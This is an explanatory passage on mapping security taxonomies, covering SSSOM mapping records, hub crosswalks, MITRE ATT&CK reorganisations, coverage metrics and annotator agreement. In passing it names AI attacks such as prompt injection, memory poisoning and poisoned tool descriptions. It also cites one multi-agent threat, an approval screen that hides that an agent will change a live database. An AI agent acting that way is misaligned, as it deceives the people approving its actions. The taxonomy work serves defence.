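The relation between two items can depend on what mappers compare, so Scarfone and colleagues ask them to say whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the results of putting each item into practice. For example, two NIST frameworks have almost identical items on managing digital identities, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The items overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use those words for the same people. Mappers should also record who will use the mapping and why, since a link that helps a manager find background reading may be too loose for an auditor.

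Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, give such records a common format. Each row has a subject, an object, the relation between them and the method that produced the match. Those four fields were compulsory in the version they described, which had 38 possible fields in all. The optional ones include the author, the reviewer, the date and a confidence score. A threat mapping might look like this:

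| Subject | Relation | Object | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.001, Indirect | has a broader match | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection | Human judgement | 0.95 |
| AML.T0051.001, Indirect | is an exact match | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | Human judgement | 0.85 |
| LLM07:2025, System Prompt Leakage | has a broader match | LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure | Human judgement | 0.90 |

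The relations and scores are illustrative. A user who needs high precision could filter out matches scored below 0.9 or those a program made by comparing words. SSSOM also lets mappers record pairs they considered and rejected. Without those rows, a missing link could mean that the two entries are unrelated or that nobody has compared them.

NIST has a label for partial overlap. The relations that Matentzoglu and colleagues recommend include "close match" and "related match", but none means exactly "overlapping", so someone converting NIST mappings to SSSOM has to choose a vaguer label or add a custom one.

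### Why two overlaps prove nothing

Software can derive new mappings from typed ones. If A is narrower than B and B is narrower than C, then A is narrower than C. If B exactly matches C, then any relation A has to B also holds between A and C. *OxO2* (Harmse, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a mapping browser from the European Bioinformatics Institute that applies 22 such rules. The browser computes the derived mappings in advance and can show which original rows led to each one.

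Overlaps can't be chained in this way. Some password theft involves misusing an AI agent's tools, so those two categories overlap. Some misuse of tools deletes data, so tool misuse and data deletion overlap too. But password theft and data deletion may not overlap at all.

Small sets show how little the two links establish. Let the numbers stand for attacks, with A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {3, 4}, which overlap at attack 3. Every set C below also overlaps with B:

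| C | Relation between A and C |
|---|---|
| {4, 5} | Unrelated |
| {3, 5} | Overlapping |
| {2, 3} | C is narrower than A |
| {1, 2, 3} | Equal |
| {1, 2, 3, 5} | C is broader than A |

All five relations between A and C are still possible given the two overlaps, so someone has to compare those entries directly. The same is true when A and C are both narrower than B, since two entries about tool misuse can be identical, overlap or be completely different. The first version of the European browser followed links without checking their types, so it could show users two such entries as a match with no clear meaning.

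Looser relations need similar caution. BioPortal, a library of biomedical ontologies, explains that "close match" doesn't carry through a chain of mappings because small differences could add up to a large error. *Applying Chaining Rules*, part of Mapping Commons' SSSOM documentation, also excludes "related match" from its transitivity rule. It does allow chaining of "broader" and "narrower" matches, although the formal standard behind those labels doesn't guarantee that this is valid. The document calls this a reasonable default that will nearly always hold.

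Inference rules can also spread a curator's mistake. Harmse and colleagues imagine a curator who enters "enlarged heart" as an exact match for "enlarged trigeminal ganglion", a swelling of a nerve cluster in the head. The software would apply every rule correctly and still produce a series of medically absurd matches. Because the browser shows how it derived each match, a researcher could trace them back to the incorrect row, and correcting that row would remove all the matches that depended on it.

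### What a hub saves and what it costs

Linking n taxonomies directly to one another takes n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks, one table for each pair. If each taxonomy maps to a shared vocabulary, called a hub, n crosswalks are enough.

| Taxonomies | Crosswalks in pairs | Crosswalks through a hub | To recheck after one taxonomy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 in pairs, 1 through a hub |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 5 in pairs, 1 through a hub |
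| 10 | 45 | 10 | 9 in pairs, 1 through a hub |
| 74 | 2,701 | 74 | 73 in pairs, 1 through a hub |

Linking taxonomies through a hub takes fewer crosswalks than linking every pair only when there are more than three taxonomies, but it reduces the work of updating from three onwards. If ATLAS were one of six linked taxonomies, its monthly releases would require 60 crosswalk checks a year with pairwise links and 12 with a hub. With fewer crosswalks to maintain, people are also less likely to miss one. *Framework versioning*, part of the documentation for the mapping tool Crosswalker, warns that NIST's public collection of crosswalks relies on the organisations that submitted them to keep them current, with no automatic alert when either linked framework changes.

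The hub loses precision because every comparison takes two steps. Suppose one list has an entry for leaks of system prompts and another has one for leaks of customers' addresses. Both map to the hub's "information leaks" as narrower entries, so the hub can't show that they are unrelated. Giving each its own hub entry would solve this, but doing so for every distinction in every taxonomy would make the hub enormous. Errors also accumulate. If 90 per cent of links are correct and mistakes are independent, both links in a two-step path are correct only 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

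Medical researchers accept some of this loss. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* describes a hub for combining patient data from different countries. Where several vocabularies have similar concepts, the hub's maintainers choose one as the "standard concept" so analysts don't have to search for every variant. Maintaining a hub can easily lead to writing another taxonomy. The OHDSI maintainers had to create a vocabulary for medicines sold outside the United States because no public one was adequate.

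Maintenance is the weakest point in the argument for hubs. A hub has its own entries, and someone must decide when to add, split or retire them. Its maintainers face the same choice between a registry, dated editions and continuous review as those of any other taxonomy. If they redefine an entry carelessly, they can damage links to every connected taxonomy at once. If they run out of money, all the links start to go out of date, whereas a neglected crosswalk between two taxonomies harms only the people who use that pair.

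### OpenCRE and AI Atlas Nexus

OWASP's *OpenCRE* (Open Common Requirement Enumeration) is a hub that connects software security documents through shared requirements, the things a secure system should do. Each requirement has a number, such as CRE 764-507. OWASP explained at a 2024 conference that one link to a requirement lets readers see how all the connected documents cover it, from threats and weaknesses to test methods and tool settings. These documents include ISO 27001, NIST's main catalogue of security controls and the payment-card industry's standard, according to the programme for a June 2026 conference (OWASP, 2026).

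SANS, a security training organisation, reports that OWASP's AI Exchange has since used OpenCRE to build a shared AI security taxonomy, which links terms, controls and concepts across several standards. The AI Exchange did this as part of forming MOSAIC, a group through which AI security projects coordinate. The members also plan to agree on definitions of basic words such as "safety", "security" and "risk".

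Requirements are a sensible hub because they tend to change more slowly than attacks. For example, the requirement to give an agent only the permissions it needs limits the damage from prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning, and will probably help against attacks not yet invented. A new attack may therefore need only a link to an existing requirement. But very different attacks can share a requirement, so a requirements hub is more useful for finding out what to do about an attack than for checking whether two taxonomies describe the same one.

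IBM's AI Atlas Nexus directly links risks from different taxonomies. It grew out of IBM's own taxonomy, described in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025). Each entry in that taxonomy explains a risk, gives a public example if one exists, and lists related risks in other taxonomies. According to IBM's *Concepts*, Nexus holds risks from the OWASP LLM list, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the MIT repository and several other sources, and the mappings between them. It stores these in a knowledge graph, a network whose connections are labelled by meaning. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* shows users how to add their own mappings with SSSOM software.

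*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company might use the system. Someone enters a planned use of AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions about insurance claims, and the system estimates which risks apply and follows the links to suggest measures against them. Linking taxonomies is useful here because a risk found through one list can lead to a safeguard from another.

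Linking taxonomies also makes version information essential. IBM's list of included taxonomies names the OWASP Top 10 without a year, so a user should check which edition the system includes before comparing its output with a newer test report.

### The shortage of specialists

Critics argue that formal ontologies need experts whom few security teams employ, and that practitioners rarely use the results. There is good evidence for the first claim. Writing OWL requires an understanding of formal logic as well as the subject, and Cimino called the remaining work on formal definitions "formidable" even in medicine. Installing IBM's *ai-atlas-nexus* requires a specific version of Python and a library for running language models, so a compliance officer who works in spreadsheets would probably need help.

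Evidence on use is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Matentzoglu and colleagues report that, in their experience, most people who share mappings use simple tables, often with just two columns. NIST itself still publishes untyped links between its Cybersecurity Framework and other documents. Scarfone and colleagues recommend untyped links when a team has few resources, and warn that having too many relation types slows mapping because the differences between them are subtle.

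Supporters reply that users don't need to learn formal logic. Matentzoglu and colleagues deliberately limited SSSOM to a flat table that opens in ordinary software, even though such a table can't express more complex statements. Specialists can build an ontology from it later if needed. Most of the benefit comes from adding three columns, one for the relation and two for the versions of the entries.

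This simpler approach is better for most companies. At ten minutes a row, one person could add a relation and a reason to all ten rows of a crosswalk between OWASP's 2025 and 2026 lists in less than two hours. Doing the same for the 155 or so entries in ATLAS is harder to justify, especially if nobody plans to use the results. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships, which also leaves fewer rows to check after the next release.

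## Whether old mappings survive a reorganisation

After curators reorganise a taxonomy, a company needs to know which of its mappings it can update with software and which ones a person has to reread. This depends on how the new entries relate to the old ones, which differed widely across MITRE's reorganisations of ATT&CK in 2018, 2020 and 2026.

### When software can move a mapping

Software can safely move a mapping if the old entry has exactly one successor, and that successor's meaning includes everything the old entry meant. Let A be the set of attacks the old entry covers, and S(A) the set of its successors. The migration test is then

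S(A) = {B} and A ⊆ B

If a new category covers everything in an old one, any rule correctly mapped to the old category also fits the new one, so a program can update the mapping without knowing which attack the rule detects. If the new category leaves out part of the old one, the rule might detect an attack in that part, so someone has to read the rule.

| Change | Successors | Relation | Can software move the mapping? |
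|---|---|---|---|
| New name or code | One | A = B | Yes |
| Broader definition | One | A ⊂ B | Yes |
| Merge of A and C | One | B = A ∪ C | Yes, with loss of detail |
| Narrower definition | One | B ⊂ A | No |
| Split | Two or more | A = B₁ ∪ B₂ | No |
| Withdrawal | None | None | No |

Merging two entries removes a distinction that can matter later. In October 2018, MITRE combined its entries for two groups of attackers, APT34 and OilRig, because new reports had made it more confident that they overlapped. Anyone with reports filed under either name could move them to the combined entry. But if researchers later decided that the groups were separate, an archive that held only the new code would not show which reports belonged to which group. Keeping the old code in a second column avoids this.

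A mapping that passes the migration test is still correct, but a claim that it provides complete coverage may no longer hold, as with OWASP's wider entry for leaked system prompts.

### 2018: new codes for the same techniques

Until October 2018, the parts of ATT&CK that covered mobile phones and attackers' preparations had their own numbering schemes. MITRE then renumbered their techniques in the format it already used for company networks, a T followed by four digits. Each old code had one replacement with the same meaning, so every mapping survived.

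MITRE redirected links that used the old codes to the right pages and kept the old website online until the end of January 2019. It couldn't redirect codes inside files that users had saved, so anyone who had charted mobile techniques in the ATT&CK Navigator, MITRE's tool for colouring and annotating the catalogue, had to update the file. A short program with a table of old and new codes could have done this, but someone had to know the file existed and run the program on it.

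The same release introduced codes for tactics and version numbers for entries. Under the rules MITRE published then, the first digit of a technique's version number went up if its name changed or its scope widened or narrowed. Mappings stay valid when a technique is renamed or its scope widens, but may not when its scope narrows. A company can therefore use the version number to find entries it should review, but not to determine whether its mappings are still valid.

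### 2020: techniques divided into sub-techniques

The July 2020 release was a much larger change. MITRE (2020) cut the number of techniques for company networks from 266 to 156 but added 272 sub-techniques, so the total number of entries rose to 428. MITRE had published a trial version in March and planned to keep it separate from the official catalogue for about three months while users commented and planned their transitions.

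Tripwire (2020), a security company, sorted the old techniques into those that stayed techniques, became sub-techniques, merged with others or were deprecated. It predicted that the reorganisation would be "a bit painful for most organizations" but worth the trouble. The difficulty depended on which techniques an organisation had used.

| Old technique | What MITRE did | Migration test |
|---|---|---|
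| Brute Force | Kept it and added four sub-techniques, such as password guessing | Passes |
| PowerShell | Moved it under "Command and Scripting Interpreter" | Passes |
| New Service, Modify Existing Service | Merged them into "Windows Service" | Passes, but loses the difference between creating a service and altering one |
| Scripting | Divided it into four sub-techniques for different scripting languages | Fails |
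| API Hooking | Narrowed it to "Credential API Hooking" | Fails |
| Hypervisor | Withdrew it because nobody had seen attackers use it | Fails |

MITRE, for example, divided its "Brute Force" entry without breaking existing mappings. It kept the general entry and put more specific ones underneath, so a rule mapped to "Brute Force" in 2019 was still correctly mapped in 2021. A company using the rule could reassign it to a sub-technique later, but didn't have to.

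MITRE could have treated "Scripting" similarly. All four of its successors are sub-techniques of "Command and Scripting Interpreter", so software could have moved every old mapping to that parent, with some loss of detail. Instead, MITRE deprecated "Scripting" and named the successors in its release notes. It moved its own examples of attackers and malware to the right sub-techniques, but a company with 30 rules under "Scripting" had to read each one to decide where it belonged.

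The change to "API Hooking", a technique in which an attacker intercepts the calls that programs make to the operating system, was easier to miss. MITRE limited the entry to stealing credentials because its recorded examples supported only that use. A rule that caught malware intercepting calls to hide its files therefore no longer fitted the entry. The release notes list the narrower scope under "New Techniques", after the technique's new place in the hierarchy and new name, which are normally harmless changes. A company that checked only the list of deprecated techniques wouldn't have seen it.

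MITRE's list of deprecated techniques for company networks has 11 entries, about 4 per cent of the old 266. MITRE split three of these into other techniques. A fourth, "Redundant Access", was too general, and MITRE considered two other techniques sufficient to cover it. A program that assumed none of the 11 had successors would have missed those that a person could find by reading the notes.

The trial version also contained mistakes. It recorded "Commonly Used Port" as revoked and replaced by T1571, "Non-Standard Port". (A port is a numbered channel for network traffic.) The two entries have nearly opposite meanings, so a company that followed the link automatically would have filed its rules about common ports under non-standard ones. In July, MITRE corrected the old entry's status from revoked to deprecated. It also restored the codes of two techniques that it had renumbered by mistake,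 so anyone who had already converted their files had to change them back. Three months of public testing caught these errors, but companies needed to try the conversion on a copy of their files.

### 2026: the end of Defense Evasion

On 28 April 2026, MITRE replaced the tactic "Defense Evasion" with two tactics, "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Giving a malicious program the name of a normal Windows file is Stealth, because the security software still works but may not recognise the threat. Switching that software off is Defense Impairment, which MITRE defines by "direct interference with defensive systems".

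MITRE divided the tactic by the attacker's intent. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) argues that the split is useful in practice because the two kinds of alert need different responses. After a stealth alert, an analyst has to work out whether the activity is malicious, but after an impairment alert, the team should isolate the affected system at once and check whether its security tools still work. The old tactic had also grown very large, and a company with dozens of rules for hidden files could have overlooked that it had none for disabled antivirus software. D3 sells software that automates such work, so it benefits when companies think they have a gap to fill, but its distinction between the responses is sound.

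Companies had about six months' warning. After a talk at MITRE's ATT&CK conference, D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* advised security teams to start preparing. At that stage MITRE planned to call the second tactic "Impair Defenses", but the name later changed, so a team that relabelled its reports early would have had to relabel them again.

For most techniques, only the tactic changed and the code stayed the same. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists 17 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE revoked, each with one replacement. Fourteen have a replacement of their own. The other three merged into T1685, "Disable or Modify Tools":

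| Old entry | What it covered | Does it pass the migration test? |
|---|---|---|
| T1562.001 | Disabling or changing security tools | Yes |
| T1562.006 | Stopping records of an attack from reaching defenders | Yes |
| T1562, "Impair Defenses" | The general entry above these two and several others | Doubtful |

The two sub-techniques pass because the definition of T1685 describes both. After the reorganisation, a company can't tell from the code whether a rule detects someone stopping the antivirus software or someone blocking its logs.

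T1562 also has a single successor, but it used to be the parent of entries on firewalls, safe mode and downgrade attacks (forcing a system to use an older, weaker feature). Those now have separate codes outside T1685. Suppose a company mapped a rule that detects someone turning off a firewall to T1562. MITRE's link leads to T1685, whose definition mentions impairing defences "more broadly", so the new mapping isn't clearly false. But a person would choose the best match, which is now T1686, "Disable or Modify System Firewall". D3 recommends checking rules mapped to the general T1562 entry first.

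Mappings of defences have the same problem. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1562 Impair Defenses* lists a control in the CRI Profile, a set of security requirements for financial companies, as mitigating T1562. The control requires systems in use to be configured securely. Secure settings could help prevent downgrades and protect firewalls as well as security tools, so moving the link to T1685 would leave out some of what the control does.

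Of the 14 techniques with their own replacements, one may still have mappings that don't carry over. The old entry on spoofed security alerts covered false messages from security tools in general, while its successor, "Modify or Spoof Tool UI", covers what appears in a tool's user interface. A rule that detects forged alerts in a log file might not fit the new entry.

T1211 was also narrowed, but it isn't among the 17 because it kept its code. Its name changed from "Exploitation for Defense Evasion" to "Exploitation for Stealth", and MITRE created T1687, "Exploitation for Defense Impairment", for attacks that exploit a flaw to break a defence. Anyone with rules under T1211 has to decide for each one whether the attacker is hiding or breaking something. A program that searched only for revoked codes would leave all of these rules under T1211.

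MITRE changed the tactic on all 17 revoked entries from "defense-evasion" to "stealth", even though 15 of the replacements belong to Defense Impairment. A program that looked up the tactic in the old firewall entry would therefore get the wrong answer, so it has to follow the link to the replacement and read the tactic there.

The Defense Evasion tactic fails the migration test because it has two main successors, Stealth and Defense Impairment, and a few of its techniques moved to other tactics, such as Execution and Lateral Movement. Some techniques now belong to both Stealth and Defense Impairment because an attacker can use them for either purpose. But where a company recorded a technique as well as a tactic for a rule, software can look up the technique to find the new tactic. People then need to judge only the rules that have no technique, or whose technique belongs to more than one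 tactic or has changed meaning. It is therefore worth recording the most specific entry that fits, even if all the company's reports use broad categories.

### One code with two meanings

MITRE gave Defense Impairment a new code, TA0112, but reused Defense Evasion's code, TA0005, for Stealth. The reuse affects stored data as well as rules. Elastic's guide for users of its security software, *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, explains that each alert stores its own copy of the rule's tactic code and name. When someone remaps the rule, only later alerts get the new values. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts labelled Defense Evasion and new ones labelled Stealth.

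Suppose a company gets 50 such alerts in April and 50 in May. In each month, 30 concern attackers hiding and 20 concern attackers breaking defences. The company remaps all its rules on the last day of April. Its searches would then return:

| Search | April | May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA0005 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| TA0112 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| TA0005 or TA0112 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| TA0005 with the name "Stealth" | 0 | 30 | 30 |

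The chart for TA0005 falls by 40 per cent, although the attackers did the same things in both months. A manager might credit the fall to a security product bought in April. The chart for TA0112 makes it look as if attackers began to disable defences in May. None of these searches can find the 60 alerts about hiding, or the 40 about broken defences, in both months.

Elastic advises users who want old and new alerts in one view to search for both codes, which returns all 100. This corrects the total but removes the distinction MITRE introduced. To restore that distinction for April, the company would need to sort the old alerts by technique, if they include one, or read them.

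The name stored with each alert shows which meaning of TA0005 applied. The date is less reliable, because if the company had missed ten rules in April, those rules would have kept producing alerts labelled "Defense Evasion" in May.

A company could also rewrite the tactic on its old alerts, but it would lose the record of how its analysts originally classified them. Adding a new field for the current tactic keeps both classifications.

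### Whether MITRE should have reused the code

Reusing TA0005 for Stealth keeps old searches partly working. In the example, a company that remapped its rules but changed nothing else would still see 30 of the 50 alerts in May. If MITRE had given Stealth a new code too, the same search would have returned none. Every report that mentioned TA0005 would have needed an edit, even those used only to look for hidden activity, and small security teams might have taken months to make those edits. Stealth is also close to what many people understood by "evasion", so it makes sense for it to keep the code.

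However, a search that returns only some of the right alerts may be easier to overlook than one that returns none. If the May chart had dropped to zero, someone would probably have looked for the cause within days. A drop from 50 to 30 could be mistaken for good news, even though the 20 missing alerts concern attackers who are disabling the company's defences. Reusing a code also breaks the rule from medical vocabularies that a code's meaning should never change. MITRE followed that rule when it retired T1562 and gave the merged technique a new number.

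New codes for both tactics would have been better. The extra edits would have been tedious but easy to automate, because a program can find every mention of TA0005 in a company's files. Finding every report that people have misread is much harder. Alternatively, MITRE could have kept TA0005 as a general heading with Stealth and Defense Impairment beneath it, as it did with "Brute Force" in 2020. Old mappings would then have stayed true, but MITRE would have had to add a level above its tactics, and software that reads ATT&CK would have needed to support it.

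### What the migration tools leave to people

Several tools now find the mappings affected by a new release. Elastic's software flags rules that cite the old tactic or a revoked technique, and shows the outdated code in each. Elastic updates the mappings of the rules it supplies, but customers have to remap the rules they wrote. For each rule mapped to the old tactic, users following the guide have to decide whether the behaviour avoids detection or disables a control. The migration test predicts that software can't make this judgement.

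Elastic's coverage chart leaves out customers' own rules if they are mapped to a deprecated tactic or technique. Such a rule may still detect the attack, but it won't count on the chart until someone corrects its mapping.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers two free tools that work with any company's products. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, describe how they fit together. On the ATT&CK Sync website, a user selects the old and new versions of the catalogue and gets a detailed list of the differences. The Mappings Editor applies that comparison to the user's own file:

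1. The user uploads the existing mappings and chooses the new ATT&CK version.
2. The editor flags every mapping that involves a changed entry.
3. It shows changes to the entry's code, name, description and recommended mitigations.
4. The user decides whether the mapping is still right, edits it if necessary, updates its status and goes on to the next.

The tools automate the search through a catalogue of about 700 techniques and sub-techniques, which would otherwise take most of the time. The user still makes the decision in the last step.

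Users also have to separate important changes from trivial ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Data Components : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists an entry on web logins in which one capital letter in a log's name became lower case, as well as entries whose descriptions MITRE cut from several paragraphs to one sentence.

Version numbers only partly help with this sorting. "Modify Cloud Resource Hierarchy" went from 1.0 to 2.0 in April 2026, when its tactic changed from Defense Evasion to Defense Impairment. Its description stayed the same apart from a citation. A company that reports by tactic needed to know about the change, but one that had mapped rules only to the technique could have ignored it. A team that reread its mappings after every major version change would have spent much of its time on definitions that hadn't changed.

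MITRE could reduce this work by stating whether each new entry is equal to, broader than, narrower than or overlapping with the old one. According to D3, the crosswalk for the 2026 split already has labels such as "Merged into new technique". If MITRE also labelled each row with one of these four relations, software could apply the migration test and send people only the failures. At ten minutes a row, MITRE's curators could label the 17 revoked entries in less than three hours. Without these labels, every company that uses those entries has to make the same judgements separately, and some will get them wrong.

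The amount of work also depends on which entries a company has used. The 17 revoked entries equal about 2 per cent of the techniques and sub-techniques in v19, so a company with 500 rules spread evenly over the catalogue would have to move about 12. Few companies spread their rules so evenly. One that specialised in detecting attacks on security tools might have 100 of its 500 rules under T1562 and its sub-techniques, and would have to move them all. Before a reorganisation takes effect, a company can estimate its share by counting the mappings that cite each affected code. It can then read a sample of those that fail the test to estimate how long the rest will take.

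## What a coverage map measures

Once a company has moved its mappings to a new release, it can redraw its coverage map and work out the percentage that managers and customers usually ask for:

C = k / n

Here n is the number of entries in the taxonomy, and k is the number of those entries with at least one mapped item, such as a test or a detection rule. The taxonomy's curators control n and can also change k, which is why coverage in the opening example ranged from 60 to 100 per cent for the same assistant.

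### Why the figure moves by itself

A company with tests for 40 of the 66 techniques in ATLAS had coverage of 61 per cent in September 2025. When ATLAS grew to 84 techniques that November, the same tests covered 48 per cent. A manager who saw only the percentages might think that someone had deleted tests. The drop does reflect a gap, because the company has no tests for the 18 new techniques. Reporting "40 of the 66 old techniques and none of the 18 new ones" would show this more clearly than either percentage.

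Growth can also push the figure up. If curators split a covered entry into m parts, and the company's existing tests fit all of them, coverage becomes

C = (k + m − 1) / (n + m − 1)

This is higher than k/n unless coverage was already 100 per cent. The table shows the same company's coverage after one of the 84 techniques splits into five.

| Change | Covered entries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 84 | 47.6% |
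| A covered entry splits, and the tests fit all five parts | 44 of 88 | 50.0% |
| A covered entry splits, and the tests fit one part | 40 of 88 | 45.5% |
| An uncovered entry splits | 40 of 88 | 45.5% |

Curators probably split entries more often for attacks that people already test for, since they need research on the variants before they can separate them. A company that tests mainly for well-known attacks could therefore see its coverage gradually rise as the taxonomy becomes more detailed.

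### Four questions behind one tick

A tick on the map shows only that a mapping exists. Whether the company would stop an attack also depends on whether the item works, whether it works against every variant, and whether the taxonomy contains the attack at all. These invented figures follow 100 attacks on a company that has mapped defences to 80 per cent of entries:

| Question | Attacks that pass |
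|---|---|
| Does the taxonomy have an entry for the attack? | 90 of 100 |
| Has the company mapped a defence to that entry? | 72 of 90 |
| Does the defence address this variant? | 36 of 72 |
| Does it work on the day? | 27 of 36 |

The company stops 27 of 100 attacks, although its map shows 80 per cent coverage. The example spreads the attacks evenly over the map's entries, but real attackers may prefer the uncovered ones.

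Even a defence that works in testing does nothing if someone has switched it off. Elastic tells customers to filter its coverage page to show only enabled rules when they check their mappings.

### What detection products cover

The most detailed evidence on ATT&CK coverage comes from *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (USENIX Security 2024). Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules that three commercial products use to detect attacks on computers, along with Sigma, a collection of rules written by volunteers. They compared the rules' labels, as of October 2022, with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK v11.

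| Ruleset | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | Not given |

The last column counts only rules that the vendor scored as high-risk, based on both the possible damage and the chance that an alert is real. Analysts are likely to put off alerts from the other rules, so about half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage came from rules with less practical value.

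The percentages also don't show how many rules each covered technique has. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while roughly a tenth of techniques had a single rule in each product. One Splunk rule was labeled with six techniques, so it alone could mark six cells as covered.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the commercial products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to find out why. For 21, the available detection methods were ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers these products watch, and eight take place on other people's websites, as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages. A vendor that insisted on 100 per cent coverage would have to add rules that waste analysts' time. Removing all 53 techniques from the denominator would raise Carbon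 Black's coverage from 55 to 76 per cent without adding any rules.

The rules are now four years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the same products today. The obstacles are more likely to still apply, since software on an employee's laptop can't detect an attacker reading a public web page.

### Whether two people would map alike

Virkud and colleagues also looked at 37 threats, such as particular malware or criminal groups, that at least two of the commercial products mention in their rules. The products agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels (12.5 per cent). For 19 of the threats, no two products shared a label.

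Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because two rules about the same criminal group may detect different things the group does. But the labels also differed where the rules were almost identical. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled this behaviour as a way for attackers to control a computer, and Splunk labelled it as a way to steal data. An analyst could reach different conclusions about the attacker's purpose depending on which product raised the alarm.

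Comparing coverage maps from different vendors is risky because two rules that detect the same activity can fill different cells. The products then seem to complement each other, and a customer might buy both and get the same alarm twice.

People who label together, under written rules, agree much more. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, had two annotators assign ATT&CK techniques to 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

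κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters because most techniques are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 sentences as phishing, with only five in common. They agree on 90 sentences, five that both marked and 85 that both left blank. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

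Ryan and colleagues' annotators reached an average agreement (kappa) of 0.68 after labelling separately, relabelling 981 sentences and meeting to settle disputes. Agreement stayed below the target of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques they found. The scores for single techniques are rough, because the annotators checked agreement on samples of 195 and 98 sentences, and 27 techniques occurred only once in the collection.

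*CTI2TTP* (2026) reports slightly better agreement on a similar task, with a kappa of 0.76 before disagreements were resolved. Some of the disagreements concerned sentences that imply a technique without naming it. If a report says that malware was still running after a restart, one annotator may label the technique that must have made this possible, while another may label it only if the report describes it.

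Kappa and the 12.5 per cent measure different things, so the size of the difference between them means little. A shared procedure probably still helps. Vendors label their rules separately, often relying on one analyst's judgement. Virkud and colleagues recommend that MITRE give vendors more guidance on interpreting its techniques.

*A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) used language models to check its ATT&CK labels because having several experts redo the work would have cost too much. But when Ryan and colleagues gave their sentences to seven open models, the best achieved an F1 score of 0.22. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and all seven were compressed versions of models from 2024 and 2025, such as Llama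 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2.5, so the result is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

A fair test of a model accounts for disagreement among the human annotators it is compared with. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) does this by calculating kappa between the model and each annotator and averaging the results. If two annotators reach a kappa of only 0.68 with each other, a model that reaches 0.68 with both is as consistent with them as a third annotator would be.

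### Who wrote the list of threats

The same formula can compare whole frameworks if someone lists threats and checks how many each framework addresses. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. One of these threats is an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" but hides that an agent will directly change a live database. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3 per cent.

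Nguyen and colleagues drafted the list by prompting generative AI with an 86-chapter description of agent systems. It produced about 1,700 candidate threats, which a professional with an NVIDIA certification in AI agents then reviewed. This produces a long list quickly, but the model and a single reviewer may miss the same threats, and the list can contain duplicates. For example, the catalogue describes in two separate places tools that run unseen behind inline suggestions, so a framework that omits this problem could be marked down twice.

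The prompts also required each threat to differ from risks that NIST's publications already cover. This kept the list focused on what is new about groups of agents, but it left NIST's own attack taxonomy, one of the frameworks reviewed, with little chance of a good score. A low score here shows that a framework adds little on multi-agent threats and doesn't measure how well it handles other threats.

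The paper reports that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's overall score of 65.3 per cent. Both can be true if scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the 2 that the paper treats as the minimum to expect. On that scale, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33 per cent. Rescaling the scores so that such a framework gets zero would reduce OWASP's score to 48 per cent.

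Vendors' comparisons can favor their own frameworks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy, OWASP, other industry frameworks and Cisco's own framework on seven dimensions. Only Cisco's gets "Yes" on all seven. Several of the dimensions, including "multi-modal" and "unified integration", match the design goals of Cisco's framework, so the others lose marks for not pursuing Cisco's goals. The table also gives ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added entries on agents and their tools three months earlier. The rating may reflect an older release, but the table doesn't show which one Cisco used.

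*MCP-38* likewise measures other frameworks against its own list, and rates the coverage of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as "None". That framework is about managing an organisation's risk in general, so nobody would expect it to list attacks on one protocol. The paper's stronger point is that forced mappings can mislead. Someone who had to map poisoned tool descriptions to ATT&CK would choose "Supply Chain Compromise", although the attack works quite differently. The map would then show the attack as covered, but a defender who followed it would find advice on the wrong problem.

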